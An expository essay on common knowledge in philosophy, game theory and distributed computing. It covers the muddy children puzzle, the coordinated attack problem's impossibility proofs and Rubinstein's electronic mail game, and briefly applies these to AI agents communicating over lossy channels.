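# Coordination Failure Without Common Knowledge: The Coordinated Attack Problem, the Electronic Mail Game and AI Agents on Lossy Channels

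## What is common knowledge, and when do two parties need it?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the concept to explain how separate parties act together. They also use it to explain why two parties who want the same joint action, reason without error and exchange any number of messages can still fail to act, because any of those messages might have been lost. Two results formalize this failure. The coordinated attack problem, from distributed computing, concerns two generals who can communicate only by messenger. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) uses a game to show how differently players behave when they have common knowledge and when they only know a great deal about each other's knowledge.

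### What a public announcement adds

Suppose every student in a class has learned privately that the instructor, Peter, will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without limit.

The example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge, which people don't separate in ordinary speech. Before the remark, the students had mutual knowledge of order 1, which means only that everyone knows. Order 2 means that everyone knows that everyone knows, and order n repeats "everyone knows" n times. If E(p) stands for "everyone knows p", then E¹(p) is E(p), and Eⁿ⁺¹(p) is E(Eⁿ(p)). Common knowledge of p means that E¹(p),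 E²(p), E³(p) and so on are all true.

Higher orders of knowledge can change what people do, as the old puzzle of the muddy children shows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) begins its analysis with this puzzle. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head", and then repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that they are muddy. The children answer truthfully and at the same time. Both say no the first time he asks and yes the second time.

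Alice works out that her forehead is muddy by first supposing that it is clean. Bob would then have seen no mud, and would have known from the father's announcement that he was muddy himself. But he said no, so Alice's forehead must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about his own. By induction, k muddy children all say no to the first k − 1 questions and yes to the kth.

The father told Alice and Bob something each of them could already see, yet without his remark they would answer no forever. Before he speaks, k muddy children have mutual knowledge of order k − 1 that somebody is muddy, but they need order k to work out whether they are muddy themselves. His remark gives them mutual knowledge of every order, including k.

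### Situations an agent cannot tell apart

Explaining why the remark has this effect requires a definition of knowing. Under the standard definition, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. An agent cannot tell two situations apart if it has seen and heard the same things in both. The definition does not require a mind or conviction, so Halpern and Moses could apply it to processors in a network.

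Under this definition, one agent's doubt links up with another's. Here is part of the picture for Alice and Bob before their father speaks, with each link labelled by the child who cannot tell the two situations apart:

**both muddy** —Alice— **only Bob muddy** —Bob— **neither muddy**

The actual situation is on the left. Alice sees mud on Bob but cannot see her own forehead, so she cannot rule out the middle situation, where she is clean. In that situation, Bob would see that Alice is clean and could not rule out the situation on the right, where both are clean. Both children know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice cannot rule out that Bob thinks both might be clean, so she cannot conclude anything from his silence.

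A fact is mutual knowledge of order n if it holds in every situation within n links of the actual one, following the links of any agent in the group. It is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that a chain of links of any length can reach. "Somebody is muddy" holds in every situation within one link but not in every situation within two, so the children have mutual knowledge of order 1 but not of order 2. The father's public remark removes the right-hand situation from the picture for both children at once. Halpern and Moses point out that the information would not have helped if he had told each child privately, without the other noticing. Alice would still have to consider it possible that Bob had heard nothing.

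Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave the same idea its usual mathematical form. Each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person learns only which cell contains the true state. Person 1 knows an event if the event contains all of 1's cell. Person 1 knows that person 2 knows it if the event also contains every cell of 2's that overlaps 1's cell. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every state that can be reached from the true state through a chain of overlapping cells, alternating between the two people.

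Aumann used the definition to prove a theorem about disagreement. If two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their estimates of some event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates are equal. Knowing each other's estimates is not enough. In Aumann's counterexample, one person puts the probability at 1/2 and the other at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can still disagree because the second person does not know whether the first knows the second's figure.

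### Where the concept came from, and whether anyone has it

David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about what sustains practices such as driving on one side of the road. In 1972, Stephen Schiffer defined the endless hierarchy in logical notation and called it "mutual knowledge", which can confuse readers of the older literature. Aumann gave his own version in 1976, independently of both. The sociologist Morris Friedell had already set out the mathematics in a 1967 technical report, which gets less credit than it should.

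Lewis was already worried about the infinite list, since no human being works through infinitely many thoughts about other people's thoughts. On Lewis's account nobody has to, because the list is a chain of implications that follows from a few conditions. Roughly, a public event occurs, everyone has reason to think everyone noticed it, and everyone draws the same conclusions from it. Aumann's example is an event at which both people are present and see each other. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, adds that believing infinitely many things is not unusual. For example, Lederman believes, for every number n above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n times.

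A harder objection is that people can lack common knowledge of something they can all plainly see. In a puzzle that Lederman published the following year, two game-show contestants look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, each wins $1,000, but a contestant who presses alone pays $100. Nobody can judge height by eye to the centimetre, so if the mast looks 300 cm tall to one contestant, then for all that contestant knows it looks 299 cm tall to the other. If it did, the other could not rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to the first. After about 200 such steps, the chain reaches a height that is too short to win. The contestants therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though any bystander would say this was obvious to both of them.

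Lederman concludes that people never have common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Immerman replies that chains of this kind often have gaps. The chain would break, for example, if the contestants knew that a thief had taken every mast between 100 and 300 cm. In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that the chain has no gaps and return to Lewis's definition, which concerned reasons to believe. A contestant may be unable to rule out a 299 cm impression yet have no reason to believe that one occurred, so the two can share endless reasons to believe that the mast is tall enough even where strict common knowledge fails. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because "there is no assurance that it will be knowledge".

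This seems the right way to preserve the ordinary idea of something being out in the open. The strict notion still matters, though, because a party that will act only when success is certain has to consider every situation it cannot rule out, however little reason it has to believe that situation is the actual one.

### When joint action depends on it

A coordination game is a game in which each player's best action is to match what the other does. The one that matters here has two parties, A and B, each of whom can act or hold back. When the occasion calls for joint action, their payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

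| | B acts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | M, M | −L, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, −L | 0, 0 |

M is the gain from joint success and L is the loss from acting alone, both greater than zero. π is the prior probability that joint action is warranted. When it is not, the parties gain nothing by acting together, and a party that acts alone still loses L.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The game in the table has one equilibrium in which both players act and another in which both hold back. If A is sure that B will hold back, A should hold back too, even though both would be better off if both acted. Suppose A thinks B will act with probability q. A's expected payoff is qM − (1 − q)L from acting and 0 from holding back, so A should act only if q is above L/(M + L). With M = 2 and L = 4, this threshold is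 two-thirds.

This calculation is difficult because q, unlike a fact about the weather, depends on B's making the same calculation about A. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, and so has to guess where the other expects them to go. Likewise, A's confidence in B depends on B's confidence in A, which depends on what B thinks A expects. Common knowledge that both will act removes the doubt at every level, but it is hard to say what weaker condition would be enough.

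Knowing that enough others are willing to act is sometimes not enough for people to act together. In a model of revolt by Michael Chwe, four people each want to join only if at least three people in all take part, and each knows only their own wishes and those of their neighbours. Suppose all four are willing and sit in a ring, with Ann between Ben and Dan and opposite Cal. Ann knows that she, Ben and Dan are willing, but she doesn't know whether Cal is. If Cal were unwilling, Ben, who doesn't know Dan's wishes, could be sure only of himself and Ann, and would stay home. Ann therefore can't rely on Ben, and because everyone else is in the same position, nobody revolts. If the links are rearranged so that three of the four all know one another's wishes, those three have common knowledge that they are willing. They can then revolt together, and in the model they do, because Chwe assumes that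 people settle on the equilibrium with the most revolt when there are several.

Lederman discusses a classroom game, devised by the philosopher Dan Greco, that extends the same point to higher orders of knowledge. Each student must write down the name of a US state, and they all win $10 if they match on any state but their own. "Maine" is the obvious answer if the professor first tells the class that she grew up there, but not if she whispers this to each student as a secret. Suppose she also whispers to each student that she is telling everyone, but that only this student knows she is. Everyone then knows that everyone knows where she grew up, yet the fact still does not seem public. She could apparently go on adding whispers indefinitely.

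Lederman is rightly cautious about what these intuitions prove. People quickly lose track of such sentences, and in experiments they did no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. A reader's intuition may therefore reflect only confusion, so the case for very high orders has to rest on proof. A finite order is enough for the muddy children, but no finite order is enough for the two generals, who insist on certainty.

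### Failure without bad reasoning or conflict

Joint action can fail because somebody reasons badly, as when a child in the muddy children puzzle stops following the reasoning at the third question. The theory excludes such failures by assuming perfect reasoners, agents that draw every valid conclusion from what they have observed and choose their best action accordingly. Perfect reasoning does not let them observe more than anyone else.

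Conflicting aims are another cause of coordination failure. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but the one who receives help first has nothing left to gain by returning it. The other foresees this and does not help, so both lose part of their crop. They fail to cooperate because they understand each other's incentives, so more information would not help.

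Parties that reason perfectly and want the same thing can still fail to coordinate if they lack shared information, and this is the failure at issue in the coordinated attack problem and the electronic mail game. Its usual source is a lossy channel, a link on which a message may fail to arrive without the sender finding out. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, state the condition in two parts. It is always possible that from some point on no message gets through, and an agent that has received nothing to the contrary must consider it possible that none of its own messages arrived. The arrival of a message is a private observation, made by the receiver but not the sender. An acknowledgement, a message that only confirms that an earlier one arrived, can share that observation with the sender, but its own arrival is then a new private observation. Below, ε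 is the chance that any one message goes missing and R is the number of message rounds.

Halpern and Moses proved that communication cannot create common knowledge in a system where delivery is not guaranteed, and this holds for AI agents as well as people. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rightly argues that agents who coordinate need to know what the others know, and whether the others know that they know it. But it also cites Halpern and Moses to support the claim that AI agents, unlike humans, can represent and verify common knowledge explicitly, through formal logic or communication protocols. Formal logic can protect an agent from mistakes in reasoning, but the agent cannot use it to find out whether its last message arrived.

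## Why can no number of messengers guarantee a joint attack?

Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops overlooking the enemy in a valley. If both attack at once they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet. General A wants to arrange an attack for the next day, but neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost in the dark, or the enemy may capture him.

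This is Halpern and Moses's version of the coordinated attack problem. They add that everything goes smoothly on this particular night, then ask how long the generals will take to coordinate an attack. The generals will never coordinate one, however many times the messenger crosses the valley.

### From gangsters to generals

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975, in a paper on the design of network communications. Their version was about two groups of gangsters. Jim Gray retold it with generals in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978), and that version caught on. Gray was interested in databases, where two sites that share a transaction must either both record it or both discard it.

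In 1979 Yemini and Cohen gave a detailed proof by induction on the number of messages. They complained that such proofs were "a difficult and cumbersome art" without better formal tools. Halpern and Moses, who call the result a folk theorem of operating systems theory, supplied those tools with their account of knowledge, first presented in 1984.

Dolev and Strong, in *Coordination Problems in Distributed Systems*, call the coordinated attack problem by another common name, the Chinese Generals' Problem. Leslie Lamport also mentions that name in his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a better-known puzzle in which some of the generals may be traitors. Lamport gave his problem a story because he had seen how much attention computer scientists gave to one about dining philosophers. His generals were still Albanian when he took the manuscript to Georgia Tech around 1980, as Lynch recalls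 in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989). His problem differs from the coordinated attack problem, in which both generals are honest and competent and only the link between them is unreliable.

### What the generals require

A protocol determines what each general sends and whether each general attacks, and these actions can depend only on what that general has seen so far and the time on that general's clock. So a general who has the same information in two situations must do the same thing in both. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) makes this point about protocols in general, and both proofs of the impossibility rest on it. Lynch counted more than a hundred impossibility proofs in distributed computing and found the same basic idea behind all of them, the limits of each process's local knowledge.

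Call one complete way the night could go a run. The generals want a protocol that meets three requirements:

1. In no run does one general attack alone.
2. In a run where no message arrives, neither general attacks.
3. In at least one run, both generals attack.

Any two of these three conditions are easy to meet together. If the generals never attack, they satisfy the first two. If they agree beforehand to attack at dawn whatever happens, they satisfy the first and third. They can satisfy the second and third if B attacks on receiving A's order and A attacks on receiving B's acknowledgement, but then B attacks alone whenever the acknowledgement is lost.

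### Removing messages one at a time

Suppose the generals try three messages. A sends "attack at dawn", B acknowledges it, and A acknowledges the acknowledgement. Each general replies only to a message that arrives, so the night can go in four ways:

| Messages that arrive | What A has received | What B has received | Who cannot tell this row from the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | message 2 | messages 1 and 3 | A |
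| 2 | message 2 | message 1 | B |
| 1 | nothing | message 1 | A |
| 0 | nothing | nothing | |

Suppose both generals attack when all three messages arrive. A receives the same messages in the second row as in the first, so A attacks there too. Neither general may attack alone, so B must also attack in the second row. B can't tell the second row from the third, so B attacks in the third as well, and A must join in. But A can't tell the third row from the fourth, so A attacks even when no message arrives, which breaks the second requirement. More messages would only add rows at the top of the table, and the same argument would apply.

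The proof covers every protocol, including ones where the generals send several messengers at once. Suppose some protocol meets all three requirements. Among the runs in which both generals attack, pick one with the fewest messages delivered by the time of the attack, and call that number k. The second requirement means k is at least 1.

If A sent the last message to arrive, there is a second possible run that is the same up to the moment of delivery, but in which that message and every later one are lost. A receives the same messages in both runs, because nothing arrives after that moment in either, so A attacks in both. By the first requirement, B must also attack in the second run, even though B never got the last message. The second run is therefore a joint attack with only k − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the assumption that k was the smallest possible number. The same argument works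 if B sent the last message, so no such protocol exists.

In the run where the last message is lost, any later messages must be lost too. B may react to the missing message by sending something new, such as a request to repeat it, and if that request reached A, A could tell the two runs apart. The proof works because the enemy can always catch that messenger too, but it can break down if only certain patterns of loss are possible.

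Without the second requirement, the generals could agree in advance that silence means attack. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a version of the problem that drops this requirement. Each general starts with an input, 1 for attack or 0 for holding back, and both must reach the same decision after a bounded number of rounds. If their inputs agree and every message arrives, they must decide on that input.

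Suppose both inputs are 1, every message arrives and the generals attack. If the last message is lost instead, its sender can't tell and still attacks, and the other general must make the same decision. Repeating this step removes every message, latest first, and the generals still attack. If A's input then changes to 0, B can't tell because it has received nothing from A, so B still attacks and A must too. Changing B's input to 0 also leaves the decision the same, because A can't tell. The messages can then be restored one at a time without changing the decision, so the generals attack even when every message arrives and both inputs are 0.

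The generals can therefore choose either action as the default, but they can't safely use messages to depart from it. A fixed plan to attack at dawn is enough only if attacking at dawn is always right. When π, the prior probability that joint action is called for, is less than 1, they need a way to adapt their action to the circumstances.

### What each general knows after each message

The second proof shows why each acknowledgement leaves its sender uncertain. When message 1 arrives, B knows that A wants to attack at dawn, but A doesn't know that B knows. When message 2 arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't tell whether the acknowledgement got through. When message 3 arrives, B learns that it did, and so knows that A knows that B knows, but A can't tell whether message 3 arrived.

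After n messages in this exchange, the generals have mutual knowledge of order n of A's plan. Halpern and Moses point out that each delivery adds at most one level. Even if the generals were lucky enough to reach order 1,000, they still could not attack, because a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge. A finite order of mutual knowledge is therefore not enough for every joint action, although it was enough for the muddy children.

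Suppose the generals are following a protocol under which neither ever attacks alone, and both are attacking now. In every situation A can't tell apart from this one, A has the same information and so attacks there too. Since A never attacks alone, B must also attack in those situations. A therefore knows, by the definition of knowing, that both are attacking. By the same argument, B knows it too.

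Therefore, if the generals attack together in one situation, they also attack together in every situation one link away. The same argument applies to each of those situations, so they attack together in every situation that a chain of links can reach. A fact is common knowledge when it holds in all of these situations. Under any correct protocol, then, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

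It remains to show that messages on a lossy channel can't produce this common knowledge. Any run has a silent counterpart, in which the generals start out the same way and their clocks show the same times, but no message arrives. Removing the last delivery from the original run, along with anything that might have followed it, gives a situation that the message's sender can't tell from the original. The two situations are therefore one link apart. Chains from either one reach the same situations, so exactly the same facts are common knowledge in both. Repeating this until no deliveries are left gives the silent run. So whatever messages have arrived by a given time, the facts that are common knowledge are the same as if none had.

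If no messages are delivered, neither general attacks, so a joint attack can't be common knowledge in that case. It therefore can't be common knowledge in any run. Halpern and Moses conclude that any correct protocol guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

Some facts do become common knowledge during the night without any messenger. If the generals share a clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

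This proof is not entirely independent of the first, since it also strips away messages one by one, but it is more general because it applies to any fact, not only to the attack. Fagin and colleagues show that the impossibility does not depend on requiring infinitely many levels of knowledge, though this proof may suggest that it does. If each agent has only finitely many possible states, as any real machine does, common knowledge is equivalent to mutual knowledge of some large finite order k, by a result of Fischer and Immerman. Such agents still cannot guarantee a joint attack, because they fail to reach order k.

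### A night when every messenger gets through

*Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) calls the impossibility obvious when any message can go missing, and raises the question of how the problem got its own name. That seems a little harsh. The generals may obviously fail if the enemy catches their messengers, but it is much less obvious that they must hold back even when the enemy catches none of them.

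When all three messages arrive, A sees a messenger leave, the reply come back and a second messenger leave. A would see exactly the same if the enemy caught the last messenger, so A must act the same way in both cases, and the generals' protocol has to be safe in both.

Neither proof uses the chance of loss, ε, so the result holds even if ε is one in a billion, as long as the generals can't rule out a loss. If it were common knowledge that the valley was clear, a single order would be enough to guarantee a joint attack.

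A loss also does much less harm if the sender can detect it. Dolev and Strong discuss a model in which every message either arrives or comes back to its sender. If there were also a fixed deadline for returns, A could send one order and attack unless it came back by then, and B would attack on receiving it. Dolev and Strong add that in database commitment the guarantee holds with one break in the network but becomes impossible again if there can be several.

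Halpern and Moses acknowledge that real generals probably don't need to attack at the same moment. But they show that no protocol can guarantee even that, if one general attacks, the other will attack eventually. The reason is probably the same as in the first proof. The sender of the last message still can't tell whether it arrived, and if nothing gets through afterwards, giving the other general more time doesn't help.

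### When messages are only late

Halpern and Moses prove the same result for a channel that delivers every message but may take any length of time. At dawn, a general can't distinguish a messenger who is still on his way from one who will never come. The generals must decide by then, so guaranteed eventual delivery doesn't help them.

Even a small, bounded uncertainty about timing prevents common knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two processors, R2 and D2. Both know that a message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after a fixed delay, say one second. R2 sends a message at noon with no timestamp. One second later, R2 knows that D2 has it.

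D2, however, can't tell whether the message arrived instantly or took a second, so it has to wait one second after the arrival to be sure that R2 knows D2 has it. The message may have arrived as late as one second past noon, so R2 can't be sure that D2 has finished waiting until two seconds past. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so the processors never complete them all. Fagin and colleagues point out that the argument still holds if the second is replaced with a nanosecond.

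A delay of known length does not prevent common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second and R2 sent one at noon, it would be common knowledge one second later that R2 had sent it. If the delay varies but never exceeds one second, a shared clock also solves the problem, provided that R2 writes the sending time on the message. Both processors then know when it is one second past noon and that the message must have arrived by then. Common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same time, because nobody can know that a fact is common knowledge before the others do, and the shared clock lets both processors identify such a time. Similarly, if messengers always arrived within an hour and the generals shared a clock, A could send an order at midnight to attack at dawn, and both could safely act on it.

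Because no physical system keeps time perfectly, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, nobody ever gains common knowledge of a new fact in practice. This applies even to the father's announcement in the muddy children puzzle, since the children may not all take it in at exactly the same instant. Fagin and colleagues suggest either describing time in coarser units, so that tiny differences disappear, or settling for weaker forms of coordination, such as acting within a short time of each other.

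In practice, however, I would not treat the two kinds of uncertainty as equally serious, because an army can ignore a difference of a few milliseconds but not the possibility that half of it never received the order.

### A guarantee and a good chance

The theorem rules out a guarantee of a joint attack, but not a high probability of one. Halpern and Moses consider a protocol with a high probability of success so straightforward that they leave the details to the reader. For example, A could send ten messengers with the same order and then attack regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through, the probability that all ten fail is about one in a thousand.

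Dolev and Strong likewise propose database protocols that keep the data consistent and make long waits unlikely. They conjecture that no protocol can reduce the probability of unwanted behaviour to zero without guaranteed communication. Letting the generals toss coins can't guarantee a joint attack either, because the first proof applies to each fixed sequence of tosses.

The generals' story specifies no payoffs and no probability that a messenger is lost. It assumes that neither general will attack unless he is certain the other will too, which makes them give up every chance of victory to avoid any risk of attacking alone. The theorem does not cover a general who weighs the gain M against the loss L, and who would therefore attack once the other seemed likely enough to do the same.

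## Why do the players of the electronic mail game ignore their messages?

The two generals never attack because they insist on certainty. Rubinstein dropped that requirement in the electronic mail game, whose players accept any risk that raises their expected payoff. However small the chance of losing a message, they still act as though no message had arrived.

### The rules

Two players, 1 and 2, each choose between two actions, A and B. (The letters now name actions, not generals.) The world is in one of two states, a or b. State b has prior probability π, which is below 1/2; Rubinstein writes p for π. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

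| State a | 2 chooses A | 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses A** | M, M | 0, −L |
| **1 chooses B** | −L, 0 | 0, 0 |

| State b | 2 chooses A | 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | 0, −L |
| **1 chooses B** | −L, 0 | M, M |

L is greater than M, and both are greater than zero. The players want to both choose A in state a and both choose B in state b. A is the cautious choice because a player who chooses it never loses anything, while a player who chooses B alone loses L in either state. In state b, choosing B is like attacking and choosing A is like holding back.

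Only player 1 sees whether the state is a or b. Her computer automatically sends an e-mail to player 2's computer if the state is b, and sends nothing if it is a. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message is lost with probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses A or B, which is the only decision they make.

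If both players could see the state, they could choose A in state a and B in state b and earn M every time. Without e-mail, they could do no better than always choosing A, which earns M only in state a. A nearly perfect e-mail system ought to bring them close to earning M every time.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, lists the ways the exchange can go and what each player can tell apart. These are the first five, with values for π = 0.4 and ε = 0.01:

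| State | 1's screen | 2's screen | Probability | Value | Who cannot tell this row from the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 − π | 0.6 | Player 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | πε | 0.004 | Player 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | πε(1 − ε) | 0.00396 | Player 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | πε(1 − ε)² | 0.00392 | Player 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | πε(1 − ε)³ | 0.00388 | Player 2 |

The list is infinite. Below the first row, each row is almost exactly as likely as the next, and the whole result comes from this.

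### What a missing reply means

Suppose player 1's screen shows t, where t is at least 1. Her computer has sent t messages, and no reply to the last one has come. Either that message was lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that one of these happened, the probability that her own message was lost is

z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

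This probability is always above 1/2. A reply can be lost only if player 1's message gets through first, so a lost reply is slightly less likely than a lost message. Player 1 therefore thinks it more likely than not that player 2 is one message behind, with t − 1 on his screen. Player 2 reasons the same way about his last message once he has sent at least one.

A more reliable network doesn't help, because the exchange ends only when a message is lost. Before it starts, player 1 can be 99% sure that any particular message will arrive. By the time she has to choose, she knows that one was lost, and she is unsure only whether it was her last message or the reply to it. If ε were one in a billion, the computers would send about a billion messages on average before the first loss, and each player would still face almost even odds that their last message was lost.

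### From zero messages to every count

For any equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A in state a, the proof derives what each player must do at each count, starting with player 2 at zero.

If player 2 has zero on his screen, he knows that the state is a, or that it is b and the first message was lost. The probability of state a is (1 − π)/(1 − π + πε), which is about 0.993 with the values in the table. Let M = 1 and L = 2. Choosing A earns him 1 in state a, because player 1 chooses A there, and 0 in state b, so its expected payoff is about 0.99. Choosing B loses him 2 in state a and earns him at most 1 in state b, so its expected payoff is at most about −1.98, and he therefore chooses A.

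Now suppose player 1's screen shows 1. With probability z, which is about 0.5025, player 2 has zero on his screen and so chooses A. If player 1 chooses B, she loses L in that case. In the other case, the most she can gain is M. Choosing B is therefore worth at most

−zL + (1 − z)M = −0.5025 × 2 + 0.4975 × 1 ≈ −0.51.

Choosing A is worth 0, so she chooses A.

Player 2 with 1 on his screen makes the same calculation. With probability z, player 1 never received his confirmation and still has 1 on her screen, so she chooses A. Choosing B is again worth at most about −0.51 to him, so he chooses A. The same reasoning applies at each higher count. If both players choose A at every count below t, player 1 chooses A at t, and then player 2 does too. So both choose A at every count.

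Only player 2, at a count of zero, has any real doubt about the state. At every count above zero, a player knows that the state is b and that B would be better for both of them, but doesn't know what the other player's screen shows. That doubt is no smaller at high counts than at low ones.

As ε shrinks, the most that B can be worth rises towards a limit of (M − L)/2, which is −0.5 here. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, use M = 2, L = 4 and π = 0.49 and find that B is worth less than −1 at every count above zero, whatever ε is.

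The proof depends on L being greater than M, which makes A the risk-dominant action in state b, meaning the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to do either. If M were 2 and L were 1, a player 1 who received no reply could expect about 0.49 from choosing B, provided player 2 chose B on receiving any message. The argument would then fail at player 1's first decision, and the players could coordinate on B after a single e-mail.

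### An equilibrium in which both always choose B

The proof assumed that player 1 chooses A in state a. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) point out in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* that there is a second equilibrium without that condition. If both players always choose B, neither can gain by changing, because in state a, matching on B and choosing A alone both give a payoff of 0.

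The players ignore the e-mails in this second equilibrium too. They do worse on average than if they always chose A, because they earn M only in state b, which is less likely.

Grafenhofer and Kuhle remove this assumption by making the payoff negative when both players choose B in state a. Player 1 then does better by choosing A in state a, whatever player 2 does. The change is natural if B means attacking and state a means that the enemy is ready, because even a joint attack would then go badly.

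### Seventeen on the screen

Rubinstein asked what you would do if the number on your screen were 17. He found it hard to imagine that anyone would choose A if ε were small and L were only slightly greater than M.

His reaction is easy to share. A player 1 who sees 17 has received 16 replies, so at least 32 messages have arrived and the players have mutual knowledge of order 32 or more that the state is b. With ε = 0.01, player 1 sees 17 or more about 72% of the time when the state is b. Yet the proof still applies with M = 1 and L = 1.01, so she must choose A, because player 2 would have chosen A if he had received no mail. Rubinstein suspected that intuition differs from the proof because people do not reason by mathematical induction.

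Rubinstein treats a high message count as intuitively close to common knowledge, and uses the phrase "almost common knowledge" in his title. Liang describes another way to look at the puzzle, in which a small positive ε is quite unlike zero. When ε = 0, no message can be lost, so the confirmations go on forever and each player knows exactly what the other knows. There are only two possible situations, one for each state. With any positive ε, however small, there are infinitely many possible situations, and a chain of doubts links all of them to state a.

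This seems the better view of what 17 messages achieve. Each delivery adds a link between the players and state a, but it doesn't weaken any of the links. At 17 messages, player 1 is as unsure whether her last message arrived as she was at one. The result seems much less bizarre if we ask how confident player 1 can be about what player 2's screen shows than if we count levels of knowledge.

### What the game adds to the generals

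Under the generals' theorem, the obvious remaining option is to accept a small risk. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows when this works. In its version of the problem, the first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared, and the generals' messengers carry endless confirmations, as the computers do. A joint attack on an unprepared enemy gains M, and any other attack loses L.

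Suppose a single commander writes the orders for both generals and wants the best result on average. If ε is small enough, the commander should order the first general to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, even if no reply comes, and the second to attack after receiving one message. With ε = 0.01, both generals attack on 99% of the nights when the enemy is unprepared. On the other 1%, the first general attacks alone, a risk the commander accepts. These orders remove the paradox without requiring anything like common knowledge.

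Coordination fails again when each general decides for himself and cares only about what happens to his own division. On about 2% of the nights when the enemy is unprepared, the first general sends his message and gets no confirmation. He then thinks it slightly more likely than not that the second general never got the message, so he stays in camp. The second general foresees this, so he won't attack after one message unless he receives another. The first general then needs a second confirmation, and so on. Each step removes roughly another 1% of the nights on which they would have attacked together, until none are left.

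Morris and Shin trace the failure to two features of this last version, both of which are necessary. The generals decide after the messages have gone out, instead of committing to a plan beforehand. Their interests also differ slightly, because each would rather the other division attacked alone than his own. If the generals could commit in advance, they could attack together with high probability even with differing interests.

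The electronic mail game therefore adds more than numbers to the coordinated attack problem. With M = 1 and L = 2, each player would choose B if more than two-thirds sure that the other would, but the exchange never makes either player even half sure. However, Rubinstein's result covers only one particular automatic exchange, while the theorem covers every way of sending messages over a lossy channel.

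### When both sides lose from a lone attack

The role of differing interests is easiest to see by removing them. Morris and Shin change the payoffs so that a lone attack costs both generals L. In the e-mail game, state b becomes:

| State b | 2 chooses A | 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | −L, −L |
| **1 chooses B** | −L, −L | M, M |

The payoffs in state a can stay the same. Suppose player 2 chooses B whenever he has received at least one message, and player 1 has sent one message and received no reply. Her expected payoff from B is still about −0.51. But if she chooses A and player 2 did get the message, he chooses B alone and she now loses L too. Her expected payoff from A is therefore −(1 − z)L, or about −0.99, so she chooses B.

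In general, player 1 should choose B without a reply if

(1 − z)M − zL > −(1 − z)L.

Substituting z = 1/(2 − ε) reduces this condition to ε < M/(M + L), and M/(M + L) is one-third with these numbers. Player 2 also has no reason to deviate. If he receives a message, he knows the state is b and that player 1 will choose B, so he chooses B too. Otherwise he thinks state a is more likely and chooses A. So when ε is below M/(M + L), there is an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses B whenever the state is b and player 2 chooses B once he receives one message.

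The commander's calculation gives the same limit. If ε is below M/(M + L), the commander wants the first general to attack without waiting for a reply. A general who bears the full loss when the other attacks alone would reach the same conclusion.

The players don't have to share the loss equally. With M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, player 1 will choose B without a reply as long as she would lose a little over 1 by holding back while player 2 acts alone, about half of what he would lose. The result may therefore not apply to allies who would each be seriously weakened by the other's defeat, even if each still cares more about its own troops.

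Shared losses make coordination possible but don't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to choose A at every count, both do best by choosing A, so the old equilibrium still exists alongside the new one.

The details of the message system also matter less when losses are shared. Morris and Shin show that if the enemy is unprepared often enough, then under any message system there is an equilibrium in which the generals are very likely to attack together. With M = 1 and L = 2, if the enemy were unprepared 99% of the time, the generals could attack together at least 97% of the time. This requires a π far above the 1/2 that Rubinstein allows.

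### Other ways of exchanging messages

When each player cares only about their own losses, whether they can coordinate on B depends largely on how they exchange messages. Morris and Shin call endless automatic confirmation "artificial and foolish", and capping the number of confirmations can be enough to make coordination possible again.

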